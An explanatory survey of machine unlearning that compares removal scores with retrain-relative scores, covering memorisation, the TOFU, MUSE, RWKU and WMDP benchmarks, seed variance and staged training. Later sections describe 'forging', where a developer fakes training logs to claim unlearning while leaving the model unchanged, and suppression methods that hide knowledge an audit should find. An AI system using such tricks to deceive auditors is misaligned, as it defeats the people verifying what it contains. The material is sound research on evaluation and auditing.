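# Judging machine unlearning by equivalence to retraining

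## What unlearning is and two ways to score it

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training data, or a chosen capability, no longer affects it. A model such as a spam filter or a chatbot consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training data. Deleting an example from that collection later does not change the parameters. As Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues point out in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022), the model then keeps information about records no longer in the database.

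Cao and Yang (2015) introduced the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They were concerned with both privacy and security. If an attacker has planted false examples in the training data of a malware detector, the detector has to forget them before it works properly again. They also mention annoyance to users, giving the example of a member of their laboratory who lent out his laptop. The borrower searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Google kept sending the owner news of the show after he had deleted the search.

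More reasons for unlearning have emerged since. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lets individuals demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models too, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes that reading as still very much up for debate. Copyright holders have sued AI companies, and *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites those suits as a reason to remove protected text from a model. For safety, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons, so that a user who gets past a model's trained refusals still finds nothing useful.

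### Retraining and its substitutes

When someone can identify the data to be unlearned, the training data is split into a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence has to be removed, and a retain set, which contains the rest. The surest way to remove the forget set's influence is to discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. Nothing in this retrained model can come from the forget set, because the forget set played no part in making it.

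Training starts from random parameter values and uses the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Formal definitions therefore count a procedure as exact unlearning if it produces the same probability distribution over models as retraining would.

Exact unlearning takes little compute for some simple models. Cao and Yang studied Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript that uses naive Bayes. Such a model consists mostly of counts, such as how many malicious programs and how many harmless ones contain a given feature. Suppose 40 of 100 malicious programs contain a feature, and we want to delete one of those 40. Subtracting it from the counts changes the estimate from 40/100 to 39/99, the same estimate that retraining would give. Retraining Zozzle on a large real-world dataset took more than a day, while subtraction took under a second.

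Neural networks have no such counts. Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so a change to an early step can alter everything after it. Retraining is also far more expensive for them. According to Mercuri and colleagues, a modern deep-learning model can take up to several weeks and millions of dollars to train. Most work on large models therefore pursues approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing parameters to try to get close to the result of retraining. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest methods, runs training in reverse on the forget set, making the correct answers there less likely. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but few of those extend to language models. For the rest, researchers have to measure whether the method worked.

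### What a model gets right without training on it

The natural test of unlearning is to quiz the model on the forget set, but a model that has successfully unlearned those examples may still answer correctly because it can generalise. A classifier trained on thousands of cat photographs will recognise a cat in a new photograph, and this ability is the purpose of training. If we remove one ordinary cat picture from the training data and retrain, the new model will almost certainly still label that picture correctly.

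How much an example's presence in the training data matters to the model's accuracy on that same example is a measurable quantity. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it as the memorisation score:

mem(*i*) = Pr[correct on example *i*, after training on all the data] − Pr[correct on example *i*, after training on all the data except *i*]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose models label the ordinary cat correctly 99% of the time when the picture is in the training data and 97% of the time when it isn't. The picture's score is then 0.02. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite case, a picture of a cat labeled "chair". A model can fit that label if it trains on the picture, but no model would predict it otherwise, so the score is close to 1.

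Real datasets contain plenty of both kinds. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the score for every example in several image collections. They trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data, and for each example compared the models trained with it to those trained without it. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs on a dataset of 50,000 images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of examples scored 0.3 or more, a mixture of unusual pictures and mislabelled ones. Typical pictures scored low.

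Feldman attributes the high scores to the long tail of the data. Pictures of birds, for example, include many rare combinations of species, angle and setting, some of which appear only once in the training data. A training algorithm cannot learn the answer for such a picture from the remaining data, so it has to memorise the picture to do well on rare cases.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score in effect measures generalisation, because it depends on whether a model can classify an example without having trained on it. The objection has some merit, because modern networks fit nearly all their training examples, so the first term is usually close to 1 and differences in the score come mostly from the second. But the second term is the one that matters for judging unlearning, since it measures how well a model does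 on an example that was never in its training data.

Language models show the same thing. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They tested two language models before and after training on this material, using ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording the model's answer reproduces. The models scored 0.98 and 0.87 after training, but they had already scored 0.36 and 0.44 before it, when they could not have known anything about the invented authors. One sample question, about the genre in which Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes, suggests why. The reference answer repeats nearly the whole question before giving "Historical Fiction", so a model that guessed "Romance" would still match most of the words.

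So a model can unlearn a forget set perfectly and still answer many of the questions in it correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues, who prefer to call this kind of removal "untraining", say it has to remove only the additional knowledge the model gained by training on the forget set.

### The removal score and the retrain-relative score

Let M stand for any measurement of a model, for instance its accuracy on the forget set. A removal score improves the worse the model does on the forget set, and takes no account of a retrained model. Its simplest form is 100% − M(unlearned). A retrain-relative score improves the closer the unlearned model comes to the retrained one. Its simplest form is the gap

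|M(unlearned) − M(retrained)|

where smaller is better and zero is a perfect match.

Suppose an image classifier labels 100% of its forget set correctly. A model retrained without the forget set still labels 82% of those images correctly by generalising. Unlearning method A lowers the original model's accuracy on these images to 81%, and method B lowers it to 0%.

| Model | Accuracy on the forget set | Removal score (higher is better) | Gap to the retrained model (smaller is better) |
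|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0 | 18 |
| Method A | 81% | 19 | 1 |
| Method B | 0% | 100 | 82 |
| Retrained | 82% | 18 | 0 |

B has a much higher removal score than A, but A's gap to the retrained model is smaller by the same margin. The retrained model, which cannot contain any trace of the forget set, has a removal score of only 18, lower than that of either method. The original model, which has had nothing removed, is closer to the retrained model than B is. Training on the forget set raised accuracy on it by 18 points (a group version of Feldman's score, with the whole set left out at once), while B lowered that accuracy by 100 points.

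If a classifier chooses among ten labels, random guessing would get about 10% right. A model that scores 0% must therefore still carry information about which answers are right.

A small gap is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two models can have similar error rates and still make different predictions. Method A errs on 19% of the images and the retrained model on 18%, but these could be entirely different images, in which case the two models would disagree on 37% of the forget set. Cao and Yang, who introduced the term "machine unlearning", compared individual predictions instead. Their measure, completeness, is the percentage of test inputs on which the unlearned and retrained systems give the same prediction, whether or not it is correct. Three of the four systems they tested reached 100%, and the fourth, a spam filter for social networks, reached 99.4%.

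### What the language-model benchmarks count

Research on language models has mostly used the other method. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) checked whether each of four leading benchmarks compares the unlearned model with a retrained one.

In TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, Maini and colleagues train a reference model on the retain set only. They then use a statistical test to compare how strongly the reference model and the unlearned model favour true answers over false ones. But Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers use the TOFU data without the reference model and only measure how rarely the unlearned model reproduces the answers.

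MUSE, which covers news articles and the Harry Potter books, uses both standards. It compares the unlearned model with a retrained one to test whether an outsider could detect that the forget set was once in the training data. Its scores for verbatim copying and knowledge of the content measure removal, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues write that an unlearned model should ideally behave like a retrained one on any measure, but they also list, among data owners' expectations, that the model be unable to answer questions about the forget set.

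MUSE's results on news articles show how far the two ways of scoring can diverge. The original model scored 63.9 on questions about the forget set, and a model trained without those articles scored 33.1. Gradient ascent lowered the original model's score to 0.0, the best possible result if lower is better. But it also widened the gap to the retrained model from 30.8 points to 33.1, so by that measure it made the model worse. A variant that combines gradient ascent with continued training on the retain set scored 31.0, only 2.1 points from the retrained model, though on verbatim copying it scored 4.9 against the retrained model's 20.8. MUSE's full table does show that the gradient-ascent model is unfit to deploy, because its score on the retain set also fell to zero, but the two columns about forgetting don't show this.

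The remaining two benchmarks have no retrained model. In *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) ask models to forget 200 famous people, including Stephen King, and treat lower scores on questions about them as better. They supply neither a forget set nor a retain set of training texts because, they argue, what a language model learns about a celebrity comes from countless documents, and finding them all would be very hard. WMDP consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, and Li and colleagues say they aim to reduce accuracy on them while leaving general ability intact. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), which presents a newer method, still equates lower accuracy on WMDP with more successful forgetting, and gives the chance level as 25% because each question has four options.

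Yoon and colleagues conclude that RWKU and WMDP measure suppression, or control over a model's outputs, rather than unlearning. They argue that a removal score cannot distinguish the two. A model that responds "I don't know" to every question about the forget set gets the best possible score, even if its parameters still hold all of that information. A retrained model would attempt an answer and would sometimes be partly right, so it would score worse. Methods built to block answers therefore start with an advantage, which grows as researchers tune their methods to the benchmark.

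There is good evidence that this happens in practice. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten content came back after researchers rephrased a question, asked it in another language or trained the model a little further. Jin and colleagues included adversarial questions in RWKU and found that these drew more such content out of unlearned models than plain questions did.

A model can also score low on forget questions while still using what it learned from the forget set elsewhere. Suppose a company trains a model on worked mathematical solutions that it had no right to use, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. If the model later refuses to answer those problems, it gets a perfect removal score but keeps the improvement. Only a comparison with a model that never trained on the solutions would reveal this.

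### When the content itself has to go

None of this will persuade someone who wants the content gone regardless of what a retrained model would do. Bogen and colleagues give the best argument for that position. A model retrained without any document that contains a certain phone number may still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman may still draw something close to him from the remaining data. A model may even infer a person's state of health from the records of similar people, once a user types in a few facts about that person. In each case retraining removes the influence of the deleted data as fully as possible, but the model can still produce what the person complained about. The argument is even stronger for weapons knowledge, because it hardly matters which document the dangerous information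 came from.

Yoon and colleagues accept most of this. They agree that a retrained model can answer a "forgotten" question from copies or paraphrases elsewhere in the data, and that keeping a model from disclosing something is valuable and often sufficient. But they argue that preventing disclosure is a different goal and needs its own name and measure, because someone has to decide how far it extends. For example, someone must decide whether forgetting Stephen King includes the films of his novels, or whether forgetting how to make a bomb includes the chemistry. A forget set settles such questions in advance, since an example is either in it or not.

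That reply is convincing for a deletion request that lists particular records. It is less convincing for the other requests, because a developer who retrains still has to decide which data to remove. Bogen and colleagues observe that to build a model that has never trained on Spiderman, a developer has to decide whether photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween belong in the forget set. The retrained model will differ depending on that decision.

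## The retrained model as a reference

The forget set determines which data a developer must leave out, but training on the rest could produce many different models. Yoon and colleagues describe the retrained model as a random draw from Train(*R*), where *R* is the retain set and Train is the entire training procedure. "The retrained model" has no definite meaning until someone specifies that procedure.

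### What the developer has to fix

A developer can copy most of the procedure from the original run, including the model's architecture and its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that are chosen before training. Yoon and colleagues ask for matched hyperparameters, but even a faithful copy leaves choices open. Suppose the original model trained on 50,000 images in batches of 50 for 200 passes, or 200,000 steps. Without a forget set of 5,000 images, 200 passes take only 180,000 steps. The developer can keep the number of passes and train for fewer steps, or keep the number of steps and show the model each remaining image about 222 times. Both count as training without the forget set, but they give slightly different models. The hyperparameters may also depend slightly on the deleted data, since the developer probably picked them because they worked well on the full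 dataset.

The order of the data matters too, except for some simple models. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) describes one exception. Its method leaves a large pretrained network alone and fits only a final linear layer by ridge regression, which is least-squares fitting with a penalty on large parameters. The best parameters follow from a formula,

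W = (S + γI)⁻¹G

where S and G are sums over the training examples, I is the identity matrix and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Deleting an example means subtracting its terms from the two sums, much as Cao and Yang subtracted from Zozzle's counts. A sum comes out the same in any order, so here there is exactly one retrained model, and the unlearned model is identical to it.

Neural networks have no such formula, and language models usually train in stages, for instance first on general text, then on instructions, then on mathematics or refusing dangerous requests. Retraining repeats the stages in their original order and skips the forget set. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) describes a stricter standard for data structures, called history independence, under which what a computer keeps in memory must not depend on the order in which the surviving items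 arrived. Retraining does not have to meet this standard, so the order of the stages is part of the reference, and anyone building it has to know that order.

### Retrained models differ from one another

Even with all of this fixed, the randomness of training makes each run come out differently. These differences are the retraining variability. A developer can remove most of it, but not all, by reusing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. Computers round the results of additions, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that training software tries several routines and picks the fastest for the hardware, and that different routines add numbers in different orders. Two runs with the same seed and data therefore still produce slightly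 different models.

The reference is thus a distribution of models. Yoon and colleagues define approximate unlearning accordingly. If L(unlearned) and L(retrained) are the distributions of models that the two procedures produce, unlearning succeeds when

Dist(L(unlearned), L(retrained)) ≤ τ

for some chosen measure of distance, Dist, and some tolerance, τ. One retrained model is a single draw from its distribution, and nobody can judge the spread of a distribution from one draw.

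The spread among retrained models also depends on the metric. In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after removing a random 10% of the training data. Across five seeds, the retrained models' accuracy on the removed images was 93.25% ± 0.45, and the success rate of a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an image was in the training data, was 0.30 ± 0.09. A two-point gap in accuracy would therefore be a clear sign that an unlearned model differs from retrained ones, while a gap of 0.05 in the attack's success rate would mean very little. A test that detects every difference will fail one valid retrained model for not matching another, so the equivalence margin has to account for this variability.

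### Why repeating the unlearning step is not enough

Unlearned models vary as well, for two reasons. The training seed determines which original model the unlearning method starts from, and the unlearning seed determines the random choices that the method itself makes. Researchers commonly train one original model and run the unlearning method on it three, five or ten times. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, explain why this misleads. For any measurement, such as accuracy on the forgotten class, they split the variance into two parts:

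σ²(overall) = σ²(train) + σ²(unlearn)

The first part is how much the average result changes from one original model to another. The second is how much the results scatter when the original model stays the same. If a researcher trains *I* original models and unlearns each of them *J* times, the average of all the results has variance

(1/*I*) × [σ²(train) + σ²(unlearn)/*J*]

Increasing *J* shrinks only the second term. With a single original model, the whole of σ²(train) remains however often the researcher repeats the unlearning.

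To measure the two parts of the variance, Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers on each dataset and ran each unlearning method ten times on every classifier. For UNSIR, which uses specially generated noise to disrupt a class, the variance of forget accuracy averaged 38.6 squared percentage points between original models and 22.9 between runs on the same model. With one original model and ten unlearning runs, the variance of the average is 38.6 + 22.9/10 = 40.9, a standard deviation of 6.4 points. With ten original models and one run each, it is (38.6 + 22.9)/10 = 6.15, a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A researcher with one original model would not notice the problem, because the standard error estimated from the scatter among the ten runs would be only 1.5 points.

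Deterministic methods are the extreme case. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the parameters that matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. Lanyon and colleagues corrected its code so that it makes no random choices and gives the same result every time it runs on the same model. Across different original models, however, the variance of its forget accuracy averaged 455, a standard deviation of about 21 points. A researcher who tested SSD on only one original model would see none of this variation.

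The training seed does not always dominate. Random Labels, which trains the model on the forgotten images with wrong labels, hardly varied at all in forget accuracy when the task was to forget a whole class. When the task was to forget part of a class, its unlearning seed contributed far more variance than its training seed (43.4 against 7.2). Researchers therefore have to vary both seeds, and Lanyon and colleagues derive the most economical split. The best number of unlearning runs per original model is about

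√[ (σ²(unlearn)/σ²(train)) × (cost of training/cost of unlearning) ]

For UNSIR this comes to about three. Even so, a 95% confidence interval two points wide would require about 184 original models, on average. A smaller check by the same researchers used a one-billion-parameter Llama language model, trained on TOFU's invented authors with five different seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the results covered nearly the whole possible range. Because the check used only one unlearning run per seed, it cannot separate the two sources of variation.

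All this applies to claims about a method. Someone who wants their data removed from one deployed model does not care how the method would have done on 74 others, and that model's training seed is already fixed. The retrained models used for comparison still need several seeds.

### When training comes in stages

The order of training stages causes a deeper problem. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, ask whether an unlearning method that does not know the order can match a retrained model at all. They measure the distance between an unlearned model θᵤ and a retrained model θᵣ by their predictions on *m* test inputs:

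d(θᵤ, θᵣ) = (1/*m*) Σ ‖Pred(θᵤ, xᵢ) − Pred(θᵣ, xᵢ)‖²

Retrain equivalence holds if this distance is at most some tolerance ε. Their question is about local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. A gradient is the direction in which to adjust the parameters to change the model's error fastest. Local methods are popular for large models because the computation they need does not grow with the size of the retain set.

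Deep networks are hard to analyse, so Yu and colleagues proved their theorem for a linear model with more parameters than it needs. Many parameter settings then fit the data almost equally well, and the order of training can decide among them. Each stage minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ(previous)‖²

where X holds the inputs, y the right answers and θ the parameters. The second term penalises movement away from the result of the previous stage. This is also ridge regression, but the final layer described earlier takes in all its data at once, while here each stage starts where the last one stopped. One model trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A. They end up with different parameters, except by a coincidence of probability zero.

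Both models then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set of *k* examples, with inputs X_U, answers y_U and step size η. Each step adds (2η/*k*)X_Uᵀ(X_Uθ − y_U) to the parameters. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels y_U, so the difference Δ between their parameters follows a simple rule:

Δ(after *t* steps) = (I + M)ᵗ Δ(at the start), with M = (2η/*k*)X_UᵀX_U

The rest of the proof splits Δ into two components. One lies in the directions that the forget set's inputs span, and the other is at right angles to them. Gradient ascent never touches the component at right angles, but it multiplies the other by more than one at every step. After some number of steps *t*₀, the distance between the two models' predictions is therefore at least

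*c*(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where ρ is a positive growth rate and *c* a positive constant that depends on the initial difference and the test inputs. For example, if the growth rate is 10% per step and two predictions start 0.02 apart, they are 0.05 apart after 10 steps, 2.3 after 50 and about 276 after 100. Two models that far apart cannot both be close to a third. Because d is a squared distance, at least one of them must fail retrain equivalence once the distance between them exceeds 4ε.

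The theorem is less damaging than it first appears. In this setting, gradient ascent drives even a single model exponentially far from any fixed target, because squared error has no upper limit. Practitioners stop early to avoid wrecking the model, and the theorem may guarantee nothing for the first few steps. Another objection is that a model trained on A and then B ought to match a model retrained in the same order, so models trained in different orders have different references. With separate references, the result takes more steps to appear but still holds, because the distance between the references stays fixed while the unlearned models keep separating.

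Yu and colleagues studied the early steps experimentally in language models. They further trained five base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The forget set was the refusal data, about 4,500 examples. The other three stages kept the same order, while the refusal stage came first, second, third or last. They then applied the same unlearning to every version, using gradient ascent or one of two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO. Leaving out the refusal stage gives all four versions of a model the same three-stage training run, and therefore the same retrained reference, so the experiment avoids the objection about targets.

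The forget score is the drop in the average log probability of "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 similar phrases, so a higher score means more forgetting. These are the scores after one pass of gradient ascent:

| Position of the refusal stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
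| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

The same data and the same algorithm gave very different results depending on the order of training. Unlearning was slowest when it came straight after the model had learned the forget set, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. In the largest Qwen model, unlearning even made refusals more likely. Yu and colleagues count one exception to the effect among the 15 combinations of model and method, though their figures contain two, both with SimNPO. Side effects also depended on the order. Under gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed between orderings by 24 points for the 13B Llama and 28 points for the 14B Qwen.

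Differences in the starting point don't fully explain this. In the two smaller Llama models, versions with nearly identical initial predictions on the forget set and the retained material still diverged during unlearning. The effect also persisted across learning rates. When the experiment was repeated on the smallest Qwen model with four random seeds, the confidence intervals were narrow at first but widened as unlearning went on.

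In a further experiment on what models forget, Yu and colleagues taught a 3B Llama model a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the compliant wordings. In four orders, the model lost only that wording. In the two orders where it had learned that wording first, the other compliant wording also became less likely. With one model and 40 prompts, this result is only suggestive, but an auditor who tests a single wording could draw opposite conclusions about models trained on the same data.

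Yu and colleagues call retrain equivalence "ill-posed" for local methods and suggest rethinking the definition of unlearning. Their evidence counts against local methods that ignore training history, but not against the reference itself, which is well defined once the training order is known. They state that their results do not cover methods that use the retain set, training procedures that prepare for later deletion, or certified methods with stronger assumptions. The variant of gradient ascent that came within 2.1 points of the retrained model on MUSE's news questions kept training on the retain set, so it falls outside the theorem. They also never trained the reference models, so their experiments show that the four versions diverge, but not how far each is from the target.

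The difficulty also arises without staged training. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. For example, a learner that stores the smallest positive example as its threshold will store 3 whether the positive examples are 3, 4 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. If the 3 is deleted, retraining gives a threshold of 4 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the unlearning method receives the same inputs both times and cannot tell which answer is right. The paper also proves that for a standard type of support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on only a few of its training examples, no finite guarantee can cover every dataset and every deletion. This result assumes that the method leaves a model roughly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. Without this assumption, a method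 could meet the definition by always returning the same useless model.

A learner can avoid this by storing more about its training data. To support deleting up to *m* examples, the threshold learner must store at least on the order of *m* times as much information as it normally keeps. This is awkward because the purpose of unlearning is often privacy. The alternative is to give the unlearning method the retained data or records of the training run.

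### What a matching model can prove

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even an exact match between the parameters of an unlearned model and a retrained one would not prove which data the developer used. Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. A developer could therefore go through the record of a training run, replace every batch that contains the deleted example with one that does not, and arrive at the same parameters. They call this method forging.

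They tested the idea against a verifier who receives a log of the saved parameters and the batch for every step of the run. The verifier recomputes each step and accepts the log if every result is within a small tolerance of the saved parameters. To forge a step, the developer draws many random batches from the remaining data and keeps the one whose result comes closest. On a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the error was about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000 images. When the developer could choose from only 1,000 examples, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. Large batches make forging easier because the variance of their averages falls in proportion to one over the batch size.

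The same parameters can thus appear in a genuine log that includes the deleted example and in a forged log that doesn't. A developer could leave the model unchanged and still claim to have unlearned the example. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm, and that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a particular algorithm.

Forging is a weaker attack in practice than this suggests. Suliman and colleagues measured how much results vary when someone honestly recomputes a training step, and found that the errors of existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of ordinary hardware noise would catch such forgeries. Suliman and colleagues also suspect that a perfect forgery from valid data, such as images with whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255, may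 be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports them by bounding the volume of data points that could forge a given step to within ε. The volume is at most of order ε raised to the power (*d* − *r*)/2, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the data and *r* is a smaller number that depends on the model. If *d* − *r* is 20, making the tolerance ten times tighter shrinks the bound by a factor of ten billion.

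The claim that unlearning is otherwise undefined is also too strong if Train includes the rule for choosing batches. Retraining draws batches at random, whereas a forger searches for batches that imitate the deleted example's effect. That effect therefore survives in the choice of batches, and the forged log does not describe a draw from Train(*R*). Thudi and colleagues themselves recommend restricting the training process to rule out forgeries.

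But their main conclusion still holds, because none of these defences works without evidence of how the final parameters were produced. A developer who is honestly testing a new method can rely on closeness to retrained models, but an auditor who doubts the developer's honesty also needs records of the process or a cryptographic substitute for them. *zkUnlearner* (2025), for example, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation took place as described without revealing the data. It also adds defences against two known ways of forging.

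Even an unlearned model that exactly matches an honestly retrained one can endanger the people who did not ask for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, for some tasks, any method that meets a definition satisfied by perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct essentially all the training data.

### When nobody can afford to retrain

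The most common objection to using a retrained model as the reference is that retraining a frontier language model is prohibitively expensive. The developer may also no longer have the original training pipeline or know exactly where all the data came from. Critics therefore favor a standard that people can apply, such as whether the model still reveals the content.

Yoon and colleagues reply that defining a goal is a separate matter from whether it can be reached. This is right, but a developer still needs something to measure against. Yoon and colleagues suggest three substitutes and ask researchers to state what each does and does not approximate.

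The best of these applies when the forget set entered during fine-tuning, the additional training that follows the main run. The developer can then repeat only that stage, and any later ones, without the forget set. TOFU works this way, and Lanyon and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to train a 1B model on it, so training with several seeds is practical.

Another option is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved just before it was trained on the forget set. This requires no extra training, but the copy lacks everything the model later learned from the retain set. It works best when the forget set came last in training, which is also the case in which Yu and colleagues found unlearning slowest.

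The third substitute is a controlled experiment on a smaller model, where full retraining takes little compute. It can show that a method fails, but success may not carry over to a larger model. In the gradient-ascent results above, forgetting was greatest when the refusal stage came first for the 1B and 8B Llama models, but when it came third for the 13B model. The 13B model also belonged to an earlier generation and had a lower learning rate, so size may not be the reason. The experiment also tests only the method, so it cannot certify what happened inside a particular large model.

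Other researchers use data the original model never saw as the reference, instead of a retrained model. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) runs the original model on held-out examples and trains it to treat the forget set similarly. This is sensible if the forget set is a random sample of the training data, but riskier if it consists of rare or mislabelled examples, because a retrained model would do much worse on those than on typical held-out ones.

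Zhang and colleagues developed a test that can be applied without a retrained model. They observe that training examples jointly shape a model's parameters, which makes the model's internal responses to those examples statistically dependent on one another. Their test splits a subset of the forget set into two random halves and records the model's responses to each. It then computes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a standard measure of dependence that is near zero for independent quantities. Shuffling one half 200 times gives a distribution of values. The tester repeats this for a subset the model is known to have trained on and one it is known not to have trained on. If the forget subset's distribution is closer to that of the untrained subset, the test classifies the forget subset as never trained on.

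Zhang and colleagues first checked the test on retrained models, where they knew the right answers. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was at least 0.97 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10 with a simpler network it fell to between 0.45 and 0.69 for subsets of 400 images. Larger subsets did better, so the test suits bulk deletions and offers little to one person who wants a few photographs removed. They then applied it to unlearned models, using 100 subsets of 1,000 images each from the CIFAR-10 forget set:

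| Method | Accuracy on the forget set | Membership inference success | Subsets classified as never trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random Labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 51% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 3% |

Membership inference cannot distinguish Unroll from a retrained model, while the new test classifies nearly all of Unroll's forget subsets as training data. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that existing measures overestimate unlearning. But accuracy on the forget set already showed a difference. Unroll scored six points above the retrained models, whose own accuracy varied by only about half a point.

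Random Labels passes the new test almost as often as the retrained models do, but its accuracy on the forget set is more than five points too high, so passing the test does not establish equivalence to retraining. Zhang and colleagues also count a higher percentage in the last column as better, and they acknowledge that the test may detect general deterioration as well as deliberate unlearning. A method that scrambled the model's responses might score 100%, which is further from the retrained models' 87% than Random Labels is.

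## How distance from the retrained model is measured

No single test covers a whole model, so researchers have compared unlearned and retrained models by their answers, their confidence over many training runs, their internal activations, and how quickly more training brings back the forgotten material.

### One unlearned model against one retrained model

The accuracy gap is still a common choice. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), which deals with models that must learn new data and delete old data at the same time, uses it as the primary measure of unlearning. But the gap does not reflect confidence. A classifier that gives a picture of a cat a 51% probability of being "cat" counts the same as one that gives it 99%, although the higher probability may indicate that the model trained on that picture.

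Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes all the probabilities into account. If the unlearned model gives label *y* the probability pᵤ(*y*) and the retrained model gives it pᵣ(*y*), the divergence for one example is

KL = Σ pᵤ(*y*) log[pᵤ(*y*)/pᵣ(*y*)]

summed over the labels. Researchers then average it over the forget set or some other collection. Suppose the unlearned model gives a picture 90% for cat and 10% for dog, and the retrained model gives it 60% and 40%. Both answer "cat", so the accuracy gap is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.23. Swapping the two models changes it to 0.31, so a paper has to state which comes first. *Learning with Unlearning* and *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) both put the unlearned model first.

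A figure like 0.23 means little by itself, because retraining variability keeps the divergence between two retrained models above zero too.

Membership inference attacks usually work from the loss, which for a classifier is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the right answer. The target for an unlearned model should be the attack's accuracy against retrained models. Many papers instead use 50%, the accuracy of an attack that cannot distinguish the forget set from unseen data. But the forget set may be easier or harder than the unseen data, so an attack can score above 50% even if the model was trained on neither. In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) ran such an attack on models trained on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants. It reached 70% accuracy against retrained models that had never seen the ten forgotten records.

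### How well an observer can tell the models apart

The formal definition of approximate unlearning compares distributions of models. It comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. Let *S* be any set of possible models, for instance all those that label a certain photograph correctly with more than 95% confidence. An algorithm achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every such set,

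Pr[retrained model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[unlearned model in *S*] + δ

Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ

ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small added allowance. Suppose ε is log 2 (so e^ε is 2), δ is 0.01, and 10% of retrained models fall in *S*. Unlearned models must then fall in *S* between 4.5% and 21% of the time. If ε and δ are both zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

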